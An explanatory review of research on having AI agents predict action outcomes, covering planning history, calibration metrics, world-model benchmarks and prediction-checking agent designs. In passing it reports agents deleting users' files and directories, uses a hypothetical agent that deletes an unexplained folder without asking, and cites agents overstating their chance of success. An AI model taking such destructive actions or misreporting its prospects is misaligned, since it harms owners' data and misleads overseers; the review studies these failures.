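# Making AI agents predict the results of their actions before acting

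## What an agent can be asked to predict

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again. People use such agents to repair software, operate web pages, manage files, and carry out tasks in simulated households and laboratories. In the simplest version of the loop, the agent learns what an action does by taking it. Researchers have tried requiring agents to state beforehand what result they expect from an action, what they will do if they are wrong, how likely the whole task is to succeed, or how they would behave in a given situation. Each kind of statement must be checked against different evidence.

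### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) gave the loop its standard form. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as the output of a command or a changed web page. It then picks an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the record of everything so far. ReAct added another kind of move, called a thought, which is text that joins the context but does not affect the environment and so brings back no observation. The text a model writes for itself before an answer or an action is its thinking trace.

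Yao and colleagues listed several uses for thoughts, including splitting a goal into parts, picking out what matters in an observation, tracking progress and adjusting a plan after something goes wrong. They did not list predicting what the next action will do, though nothing in the method prevents it.

The method worked well for its time. It beat systems trained on a thousand to a hundred thousand task instances by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and found that neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained it. The same doubt applies to any rule that an agent must write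 something before it acts, because the writing may not be the cause of any good results.

In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) call a ReAct-type agent a reactive executor because it produces one action per call to the model and then waits for the observation. This lets the agent base each choice on what has actually happened, but it takes a lot of computation, since the model must process the growing context again for every action. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls before the user gets a response. The main weakness for reliability, though, is that the agent learns an action's effect only after taking it, which does almost no harm when it reads a file but may be too late when it deletes one.

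### Expected effects in classical planning

AI programs used expectations about actions long before language models existed. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot at Stanford Research Institute. The program had a description of each available action, which gave its name, its preconditions (what must be true before the robot can do it) and its effects (which statements about the world it makes true and which it makes false). *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), a later paper on the same robot, uses going through a door as an example. The robot must be in the first room, and the door must connect that room with the second. Afterwards, the program deletes the statement that the robot is in the first room and adds the statement that it is in the second. The program assumes that everything the description does not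 mention stays the same.

Real robots bump into things, so the plan needed supervision while it ran. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described PLANEX1, a program that did this. Before each step, it searched backwards from the end of the plan for the latest point whose requirements were met in the robot's current model of the world, then executed the action after that point. If an action had failed, the search led back to the same action and the robot tried again. If no point's requirements were met, the program requested a new plan.

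Fikes worked through a task in which the robot has a faulty map and must push three boxes together. The robot runs into a box that it did not know about, photographs it, adds it to the map and tries again. It discovers that two of the boxes are already side by side, and skips the push that would have joined them. Then it finds a closed door where the map shows an open one, and plans a detour through two other doors.

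PLANEX1 checked only the effects of an action that a later step or the final goal relied on, so it could miss damage to anything else. An agent with the same limitation could damage someone's files without noticing.

A language model agent usually has no hand-written list of its actions' effects, so it must predict them itself. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the agent states that it expects to move a glass cup to the oven, but the simulator reports that the oven is not open. The mismatch is a signal to stop and plan again. They caution that a matching outcome does not prove that the strategy is sound, and that comparing outcomes with expectations does not prevent irreversible errors.

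### Four kinds of prediction

Suppose the owner of a nearly full disk asks an agent to free at least 50 gigabytes by deleting old backups, without losing anything anybody still needs. The agent finds a folder of archives and prepares a command to delete every archive more than 90 days old.

An outcome prediction is an agent's statement, made before it acts, of what the action will do. For example, the agent might write that a command will delete twelve archives and free 60 gigabytes. Once the command has run, a check of the file system shows within seconds whether the prediction was correct.

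A contingency is a possible departure from the expected outcome, stated in advance together with what the agent will do about it. For example, the agent might write that if deleting the archives does not free up space, the backup program must still have them open, and that the agent will then restart that program. On many systems, a deleted file takes up space until every program using it has closed it. A contingency can fail because the agent did not list the problem that occurs, or because the remedy does not work.

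A success forecast is a probability, given by the model, that an attempt at the whole task will succeed: say 90% that the owner ends up with 50 gigabytes free and every needed file intact. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define it as

$$P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

where *M* is the model, *t* the task and $\mathcal{I}$ the information available at the moment of asking. The forecast can therefore change between the start of the work, the middle and the end. In their experiments a separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, supplies the number.

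A self-prediction is a model's statement of how it would behave in a described situation. For example, a model might predict that if it found a folder whose purpose nobody had explained, it would ask the owner before deleting anything. No command output can confirm this, so someone has to put the model in that situation and watch what it does. A self-prediction also differs from the second half of a contingency, which is a plan the agent can make come true by following it. A self-prediction describes what the model would do whether or not anyone reminds it of the prediction.

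Any one of these predictions can hold while the other three fail. For example, the command may delete twelve archives and free 60 gigabytes, as predicted, but one of the archives may have been the only copy of a customer database. The task would then have failed despite the 90% forecast, and the contingency about open files would not have covered the problem. The agent may also go on to delete an unexplained folder without asking.

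Alternatively, the free space does not rise, so the outcome prediction is wrong. The cause is the one given in the contingency, and restarting the backup program frees the 60 gigabytes. But the agent then keeps tidying up and deletes the unexplained folder, which contradicts its self-prediction. The folder held the owner's tax records.

The forecast can also turn out right by luck. Suppose the command frees only 10 gigabytes because most of the archives are links to files on another disk, which the agent had not foreseen. The agent then deletes the unexplained folder without asking. The folder happens to hold 45 gigabytes of backups that nobody wanted, so the owner gets the space and loses nothing.

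If the agent asks about the folder, as it predicted, and the owner wants to keep it, the disk stays nearly full. Of the four statements, only the self-prediction turns out to be true.

An agent that usually predicts the outcomes of its actions correctly can also fail a task simply because the task is long. If each prediction independently has a 95% chance of being right, the agent has only about a 36% chance of being right about all of twenty actions. When a prediction is wrong, whether the agent still completes the task depends on how well it recovers.

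Deletions like this do go wrong in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* involves junctions, which are links that make a folder appear in a second place, so a deletion in one location can remove files in another.

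### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast that a task has a 90% chance of success can still be right if the task fails, because about one in ten such tasks should fail. Judging probabilities therefore requires many forecasts, and two properties of those forecasts matter.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. A developer needs calibration to estimate how many of next month's tasks will fail, and discrimination to pick out the doubtful tasks and pass them to a person.

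The Brier score reflects both. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts, and in its usual modern form it is the mean squared distance between forecast and result:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast for case *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 if the case succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for both possible results, so it gives twice these values and runs from 0 to 2.)

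Expected calibration error isolates calibration. It sorts the forecasts into *M* bins, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of successes there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In this formula, $|B_m|$ is the number of forecasts in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of forecasts, acc is the share of successes, and conf is the average forecast. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as the calibration measure scientific papers usually report.

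AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained AUROC to radiologists this way in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, a reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 of them from patients with disease, had an AUROC of 0.893.

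Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success for each of ten tasks, and six succeed. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each success and 0.8² = 0.64 for each failure, so the Brier score, which is the mean squared error, is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. All ten forecasts fall into one bin, where the average forecast is 0.80 and the share of successes is 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.20. The forecasts are tied in all 24 pairs of a success and a failure, so AUROC is 0.5.

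If the agent had forecast 60% each time, its Brier score would have dropped to 0.24 and its calibration error to zero. Its AUROC would still be 0.5, because identical forecasts don't distinguish the successes from the failures. The table also includes an agent with the opposite fault.

| Forecasts for ten tasks, six of which succeed | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
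| 60% for every task | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% for the six successes, 20% for the four failures | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The agent in the bottom row ranks the tasks perfectly but has the worst Brier score of the three, because its predicted probabilities are far too low.

A little algebra explains the top two rows. If a share *q* of the tasks succeeds and the agent always forecasts *f*, the Brier score equals

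$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

If *q* is 0.6, the second term is 0.24 whatever the agent forecasts, and a forecast of 80% adds 0.2² = 0.04. The best constant forecast is therefore the observed frequency, as Brier pointed out. Similarly, if *q* is the agent's own estimate of its chances, the agent cannot expect to improve its score by stating any number other than *q*.

These measures can mislead when samples are small. A perfectly calibrated agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success on each of ten independent tasks will succeed on six or fewer about 12% of the time, so the top row alone would be weak evidence of overconfidence. The calibration error also depends on how forecasts are binned, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition left the choice of bins ambiguous. With a single bin for all forecasts, the error in the bottom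 row would be 0.34 instead of 0.50.

Kaddour and colleagues report all three measures and the average forecast minus the actual success rate. That difference is 0.20 in the top row. It was far larger for some of the agents they tested, which succeeded on 22% of tasks but forecast a 77% success rate.

None of these scores measures whether a prediction influenced the agent's action. A stated reason or prediction is faithful if it influenced the action it accompanies. Even an accurate one is unfaithful if the agent would have acted the same way without it. Researchers test for this by, for instance, altering the statement and checking whether the action changes.

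Anyone deciding whether to require an agent to predict the results of its actions needs to know if this makes the agent more reliable, if the predictions are accurate and well calibrated, and if they affect which actions the agent chooses.

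## How accurately language models predict the effect of an action

Predicting the result of an action can help an agent only if the predictions are right often enough. To measure their accuracy, researchers record an agent working in a real environment. They show a language model the record up to and including one of the actions, ask it to predict the next observation, and compare its prediction with what the environment returned. A model used this way is called a world model, a term for anything that predicts the next situation from the current situation and an action.

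In this test, the model has to produce the whole observation, such as a full screen of terminal output. An agent would normally write less before acting, perhaps only that a command will delete twelve archives.

### Comparing a prediction with reality

Exact match, the strictest comparison, counts a prediction as correct only if its text is identical to the real observation. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a conservative lower bound, because several wordings can describe the same state. Exact match also treats all errors alike, so a wrong timestamp lowers the score as much as a missing file.

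Measures of textual similarity give partial credit, but often for the wrong content. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made one version of an observation that lost irrelevant content but kept the item the agent needed for its next action, such as the product it was about to click, and another that lost that item but kept almost everything else. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, gave the version without the needed item the higher score, 0.97 against 0.86. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also scored that version higher, at 0.82 against 0.47.

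Huang and colleagues proposed measuring whether an agent would act the same way on both observations. They take a fixed reference agent and the action $a^*$ that came next in the record, and compute

$$R = -\left|\,\bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, \hat{s}) - \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, s)\,\right|,$$

where *h* is the history, $\hat{s}$ the predicted observation, *s* the real one, and $\bar{\ell}$ the average log-probability per token that the reference agent gives to the action. The best possible value is zero, which means that the prediction makes the action neither more nor less likely. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, this measure gave the harmless version 0.76 and the harmful one 0.10.

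The result depends on the choice of reference agent, and the measure considers only the next action, so it can miss an error that matters later. For example, an agent might delete old backups and then check the free space. It would run that check whether or not its prediction mentioned that one of the backups was the only copy of a customer database.

### Scores across seven kinds of environment

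The broadest benchmark is AgentWorldBench, from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026). It contains 2,170 actions that five models took on nine existing benchmarks, along with the real observation that followed each action.

GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real observation and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency with earlier turns, realism and quality (being complete without being wordy). Its instructions allow for unpredictable details, so a process number only has to look like a process number, but the contents of a file or the result of a calculation must match exactly. The final score is the average of the ratings, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

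Five proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had average scores between 54.6 and 58.3. Good formatting can make up for a false statement, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58% of the predictions were right. When the Qwen Team compared three judge models, all three gave the predictions their highest scores for format and consistency and their lowest for factuality.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four of the seven domains with the same judge.

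| Domain | What the model must predict | GPT-5.4 | Best of the five models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A tool's reply, such as a database record | 70.1 | 70.1 | – |
| Web search | Search results or page extracts | 37.3 | 37.3 | – |
| Terminal | Command output | 53.7 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Software engineering | File contents, edits, program output | 66.3 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Android | The next screen, as text | 60.0 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
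| Web pages | The next page, as text | 51.8 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| Desktop | Windows and their contents, as text | 68.6 | 70.2 | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol averages 59.7 across the four domains, slightly better than GPT-5.4 at 57.9. The Qwen Team trained its own model specifically to predict observations, but that model scored only 58.7 overall and 37.8 on web search.

Web search results are much harder to predict than the output of terminal commands because the record mostly doesn't contain them. A terminal command follows fixed rules and acts on files that the agent may have listed or created a few steps earlier. A search result depends on what other people have published, which changes constantly. The benchmark also gives no credit for factuality to a prediction that contradicts the reference answer, however plausible it looks. Even better models may be limited in how well they can predict search results,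 since an agent usually searches because it does not know what it will find.

Information about the environment helped more than the newer model did. Trace2Env, a system built by Long and colleagues, compiles notes from recordings of earlier sessions and tracks what has changed in the current one. With notes from just 20 sessions, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the terminal domain from 55.8 to 65.4.

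### From single steps to long simulations

Text games were an early testing ground because the game program provides the true state after every move. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, prompted models to predict how each action changed the state of a game. Li and colleagues extended this work from single steps to whole tasks, and also tested the effect of fine-tuning, which is further training, on records of the environment.

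Li and colleagues used five environments: the household game ALFWorld, the shopping site WebShop, the simulated science laboratory SciWorld, the text adventures of TextWorld, and StableToolBench, which simulates calls to software tools. The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the actual result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of seven large models tested with a prompt alone, and Qwen2.5-7B is a much smaller model that they fine-tuned.

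| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

Adding examples to the prompt stopped helping after about 10 to 20. Fine-tuning used tens of thousands of recorded sessions for each of the first four environments and 160,000 single calls for StableToolBench.

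The world model scored almost perfectly on ALFWorld and SciWorld, but in both environments it received the simulator's description of the starting state, which can include things like the contents of a closed drawer. An agent about to open the drawer does not have that information, so its predictions would probably be worse.

Li and colleagues tested longer simulations by having an agent carry out a task with the world model supplying every observation. They then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the same agent's success rate when working directly in the real environment. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, it averaged 0.96 on ALFWorld, 0.91 on SciWorld and 0.92 on TextWorld, but 0.67 on WebShop, where the model was again worst at predicting search results. When the simulation began with real search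 results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The consistency ratio can be high even when replay fails on tasks the agent solved in the real environment, because the replayed actions may succeed on other tasks instead. Huang and colleagues therefore also checked how many of the tasks solved in the real environment were solved on replay. For GPT-5 on WebShop, the consistency ratio was 0.91, but replay succeeded on only 73% of the tasks the agent had originally solved.

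### Predicting machine learning experiments

Training a machine learning model can take hours, so predicting the result reliably would save a lot of computing. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 497,000 logged programs. The model reads a program and a description of the data, then predicts what the program will print, including any error message and the score it will report.

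MLE-World predicted the outputs of 1,700 new programs for 17 machine learning competitions. A judge model counted a prediction as correct if it would lead a programmer to the same repair as the real output or, for programs that ran successfully, if the predicted results were close to the real ones. MLE-World was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model working from a prompt.

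Much of that lead came from MLE-World's familiarity with the 17 competitions, which were all in its training data. On three competitions that Ko and colleagues left out of training, its score fell to 53.3%, while DeepSeek scored 42.1%. Even a rule that always predicted the competition's typical score came within 5% of the real score in 55.2% of cases, compared with 78.1% for MLE-World.

Accuracy also depended on whether the cause of the outcome was visible in the code. MLE-World identified every syntax error, but only 61.7% of the programs that ran out of time or were interrupted. To predict a timeout, it has to estimate the running time from the size of the data and the model.

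MLE-World begins each prediction by naming one of 82 outcomes, either a clean run or one of 81 types of error. It also gives a confidence score, which is the probability it assigns to the most likely outcome. When Ko and colleagues sorted the test programs into five groups by confidence, accuracy was higher in each more confident group. An agent that skipped real runs when confidence was high needed 4.5 hours of computing per trial, compared with 5.5 hours for one that skipped runs at random, and the final results were about equally good.

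However, the confidence score is a poor guide to which predicted results to believe. It measures how likely the program is to run, and a program can run cleanly and still perform worse than expected. A confidence of 0.90 therefore does not mean that the whole prediction has a 90% chance of being right. Among predicted successes above that threshold, the predicted score was more than 5% away from the real one in 15.5% of cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.50, which let through nearly all the predicted successes, raised the figure only to 17.8%.

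Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied less detailed forecasts of how much a proposed change, such as a different training method, would improve a result. Their 2,653 experiments had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. They compared the predicted and actual rankings of the proposals in each of five research settings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

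Claude Opus 5 averaged a correlation of 0.51 when it had only a description of the setting and the proposal, and 0.77 when it also had records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In one setting, raising its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models in that setting, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Giving an agent a log of what similar actions did before may therefore improve its predictions more than giving it extra time to reason.

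### How errors accumulate

A model that predicts single steps well may still be unable to forecast a long sequence. If it is 95% accurate per step and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is $0.95^n$, which falls below one half at fourteen steps and is about 36% at twenty. To have a 90% chance of getting all twenty right, the model would need about 99.5% accuracy per step.

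This matters most when an agent plans several steps ahead without acting. An agent that takes each action after predicting its result can base the next prediction on what actually happened.

The 36% figure is too pessimistic if many errors don't matter. If only one in five does, the chance of a forecast without an error that matters is $(1 - 0.05 \times 0.2)^{20}$, or about 82%. Results from Li and colleagues show this effect. Their fine-tuned model matched the real observation exactly in 70.6% of TextWorld steps. Tasks in a similar set-up by Huang and colleagues took around ten steps. If errors were independent, only 3% of forecasts of that length would have no mismatch. Yet the actions that agents chose inside the simulation kept 92% of their real success rate, so many of the mismatches must have been harmless, such as differences in wording.

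Errors also tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so more of the forecasts for other tasks contain no errors. If accuracy per step is 99% on half the tasks and 91% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but about 48% of twenty-step forecasts contain no errors.

On the other hand, the calculation is too optimistic about what happens after a mistake. Researchers usually measure per-step accuracy by giving the model a correct history, but in a long forecast the model builds on its own predictions. If errors were independent, an average of 19 out of 20 steps would be correct. In the worst case, where every step after the first error is also wrong, the average is about 12.

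Long and colleagues found an extreme case of compounding errors when they had an agent carry out ALFWorld tasks in a simulation run by a prompted language model. The agent succeeded on 97% of the tasks in the simulation, but only 3% succeeded when they replayed its actions in the real game. In one example, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The language model wrongly predicted that the object was now in place, and all its later predictions were consistent with that error. In the real game, the object would have stayed in the agent's hands. Most ALFWorld tasks involve putting an object somewhere, so a single error of this kind could make most of them fail. With Trace2Env as the simulator, 85% of the tasks succeeded on replay.

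A model can correctly predict what a command prints but miss how the command changes the system. For example, deleting a file often prints nothing, so a model that predicts no output is right. But if it doesn't account for the deletion, it may later predict the contents of a file that no longer exists. A test that compares only visible text won't detect the error until that later step.

### Predicting what the decision depends on

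An agent rarely needs to foresee every detail. Before it deletes old backups, for example, it needs to know which archives the command will remove and whether any of them is the only copy, but not the order in which their names will appear. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 31 text-based environments in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* and found that results depended mainly on how well a model predicted a few key steps. The total number of steps was a poor guide to how hard a task was.

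How accurately a world model predicts every detail is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful it is. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish accurate prediction from good decisions. They had agents state what they did not understand about an environment, then trained the agents on those points. This worked better than training them to predict the full next observation.

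An imperfect prediction can be about as useful as the real result. Ko and colleagues had a model combine four candidate programs into a new one in about 150 situations taken from recorded work on the machine learning competitions. When the model saw only the code, the new programs reached an average competition percentile of 14.0. The average was 20.6 when it was also given MLE-World's predicted outputs and 20.4 when it was given the real outputs instead, which is well within the margin of error. The predictions contained mistakes, but they gave the model enough information about which programs would fail, and why, to guide its next attempt.

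## Stating an expected result and comparing it with what happens

The simplest way to use an outcome prediction is to write it down before the action and check it against the observation afterwards. With the nearly full disk as the example, one turn of this loop has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes every archive more than 90 days old.
2. It writes an outcome prediction: the command will delete twelve archives and free 60 gigabytes.
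3. It runs the command.
4. It compares the prediction with the observation. Suppose the free space has grown by only 10 gigabytes.
5. If the two agree, the agent moves on to its next action. Here they disagree, so it looks for the reason and makes a new plan.

Requiring an agent to state an expected result and compare it with what happens could help in two ways. Writing the prediction might lead the agent to drop a bad action before taking it, and making the comparison might help it notice an unexpected result it would otherwise have missed. A good test has to separate these two effects from each other and from the effect of writing more text.

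In *PreAct*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested an early version by telling a ReAct agent to predict at each step what it might observe and how it would respond, and to rethink its plan when the real observation differed. With GPT-4, success rose from 68% to 78% on household tasks and from 37.5% to 43.1% on operating system tasks. It stayed at 51.3% on database tasks, and the score on a set of lateral thinking puzzles fell from 29.0 to 24.9. In one database task, the standard ReAct agent and the predicting agent both used a column name that did not exist. The standard agent kept using it, while the predicting agent looked up the real names.

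Fu and colleagues also varied how many earlier predictions stayed in the agent's context. On the operating system tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 40.9% of the time when the context kept none of them, 42.3% when it kept the latest one and 43.1% when it kept them all. With no predictions in its context, the agent had nothing to compare the observation with, but it still achieved about three fifths of the gain over ReAct. Writing the predictions may have mattered more than checking them, although differences of one to three points are too small to be sure.

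### A direct test in molecule design

In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested the requirement more directly by giving the same model the same task with and without it. The task was to design molecules that are easy to synthesise, resemble known drugs, and score high for activity on one protein and low on two others. An evaluator program returned these five properties and an overall score. Each search could submit up to 3,000 different molecules.

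The agent was a Qwen3-8B model with one tool for analysing molecules and another for evaluating them. It started from three molecules in the current pool and wrote a new one as a line of text. It then predicted all five properties and the overall score before calling the evaluator. When the evaluator returned the real values, the agent wrote one sentence comparing them with its prediction and proposed the next molecule.

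A second agent had the same tools but made no predictions. Li and colleagues also tested one-shot generation, in which a model proposes molecules in a single round without tools and so never compares a prediction with a result. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best molecule's overall score across five runs.

| Set-up, without further training | No predictions | With predictions |
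|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B agent with tools | 4.071 ± 0.106 | 4.329 ± 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B, one-shot | 4.088 ± 0.201 | 4.150 ± 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one-shot | 3.966 ± 0.022 | 3.935 ± 0.061 |

The agent's gain of 0.26 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five runs. The gain of 0.06 for one-shot generation is less than half its standard error, and the weaker Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with predictions. The agent without predictions did no better than one-shot generation, so tools alone did not help.

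The required format puts the molecule before the prediction, so a prediction can only help with later molecules, through the comparison with the actual result. This is consistent with the lack of a clear gain in one-shot generation, where there is no comparison. However, an agent that knows it must predict five properties may think about them before it picks the molecule.

The two agents used the same model and tools, and neither had extra training, so these factors do not explain the gain. Model size does not explain it either, because Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, reached only 4.172 without predictions.

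But the tests do not show that the content of the predictions mattered. The predicting agent wrote more text before each evaluation, followed a stricter format and named all five goals every time, and any of these might have helped by itself. Li and colleagues did not test this with a control agent that filled in the same form with figures that predict nothing, such as the known properties of the previous molecule. A larger share of the predicting agent's molecules were also valid (39% against 30%). Invalid molecules counted toward the budget of 3,000 evaluations, so the predicting agent had roughly 250 more useful evaluations.

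Li and colleagues then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. The evaluator's score made up 80% of the reward and prediction accuracy made up 20%. Rewarding accuracy can also lead an agent to choose actions with easily predicted results. Training raised the molecule score only from 4.329 to 4.385, which is within the variation between runs.

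The trained system also did better with predictions than without them on four other tasks. On ALFWorld, its success rate was 30.0% without predictions (standard deviation 6.1 points) and 43.6% with them (standard deviation 4.0 points). In a geometry problem that involved packing 26 circles into a unit square, the sum of the circles' radii was 2.50 without predictions and 2.62 with them.

On the geometry problem and two other mathematical tasks, however, removing the predictions also removed the reward for accurate ones, so those results cannot separate the effect of stating a prediction from that of training on it. *WMLLM* calls the ALFWorld result preliminary and does not say whether the reward was also removed there. The ALFWorld agent also had a lot of room to improve. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an ordinary ReAct-type agent using Qwen3.5-9B solved 92% of the tasks without stating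 predictions.

### Learning from a mismatch

The agent in *WMLLM* spends one sentence on each comparison. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built an agent that does much more with a failed prediction. Suppose it expects a compound to survive heating to 100 °C, and the compound decomposes. The temperature may be the cause, but so may the length of heating or the vessel. EvoBelief records possible explanations as testable rules of the form

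$$C \land A \Rightarrow Y,$$

which means that when condition *C* holds, action *A* will have the observable result *Y*. It then collects evidence from later tasks or from experiments of its own. A rule can influence predictions and plans only after independent tests have supported it, and the surprise that first suggested the rule is not enough.

A control version predicted with the same language model but without learned rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory that some papers call SciWorld.

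| Benchmark and model | ReAct | Predictions only | Predictions and learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.6 | 42.5 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 46.3 | 44.8 | 76.1 |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.6 | 46.7 | 64.4 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 53.3 | 71.1 |

Predictions alone beat ReAct in two cases and lost in the other two. When the agents also had a memory of earlier actions and their effects, predictions alone beat it in three cases out of four. EvoBelief did best in all eight comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to come from what the agent learns when its predictions fail. However, the comparison is between whole systems, and EvoBelief can also chain its rules into short plans, which the control version cannot.

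### Running a batch of actions until one surprises

Checking predictions can also make an agent cheaper to run. A batched agent writes several actions in one model call instead of making a separate call for each. This costs less, but the agent cannot react to what happens between actions, so if the second action fails, it still carries out the third.

Zhu and colleagues proposed expectation-observation consistency verification to fix this. The agent writes up to five actions in one call and adds a short outcome prediction, which they call an expectation, to each. A program carries out action *j*, receives the observation $o_{j+1}$, and compares it with the expectation $\hat{o}_{j+1}$ to get a consistency score:

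$$v_{j+1} = V(o_{j+1}, \hat{o}_{j+1}).$$

If the score is above a threshold, the program runs the next action without calling the model. Otherwise it discards the rest of the batch, and the agent plans again from the latest observation. For text, *V* converts both sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. The threshold is 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. For images, the agent's own model checks whether the picture matches the expectation.

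In one ScienceWorld task, GPT-5.5 had to make sugar water. It planned a batch of actions to turn on the sink, fill a cup, add sugar, mix, and select the sugar water. The simulator's output showed that the sink held no liquid, so the cup stayed empty. The ordinary batched agent still added sugar to the empty cup and tried to mix it. When the agent had stated the results it expected, the program stopped the batch at the failed filling step, and the agent worked out another way to get water.

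The next table compares the three ways of acting, with results averaged over two or three models per benchmark. EB-Habitat is a household simulation in which the agent sees images. Scores run from 0 to 100, and cost is the total of input and output tokens, weighted by their prices.

| Benchmark | Step by step | Batched | Batched with expectations | Cost of the last, relative to step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
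| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 0.65 |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 0.69 |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 0.71 |

Stating expected results recovers the performance lost by batching actions, and the agent still costs 29 to 35% less to run than one that acts step by step. The agent does not outperform the step-by-step one. Across 28 matched comparisons, the average difference in score was 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.43). On ALFWorld, where Zhu and colleagues broke down the costs for two models, most of the saving came from shorter thinking traces, because the agent reasons once per batch instead of once per action.

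An agent that states expectations can do better than one that relies on error messages alone. Zhu and colleagues also tested a batched agent that stopped only when the environment reported a failed action. It used fewer tokens but scored 3.7 points lower than the agent with expectations on ALFWorld and 5.2 points lower on ScienceWorld, with one model tested on each benchmark.

The agent writes no expectations for actions that gather information, such as looking inside a drawer, because a wrong guess about the contents would not mean that anything had gone wrong. The program still carries out these actions, but it discards any later action in the batch that would change something, because the agent chose that action without the new information.

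The saving depends on this exception. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent used 2.45 million weighted tokens with the exception and 3.96 million without it, which is more than the 3.79 million it used when acting step by step. It solved 94.8% of the tasks each time.

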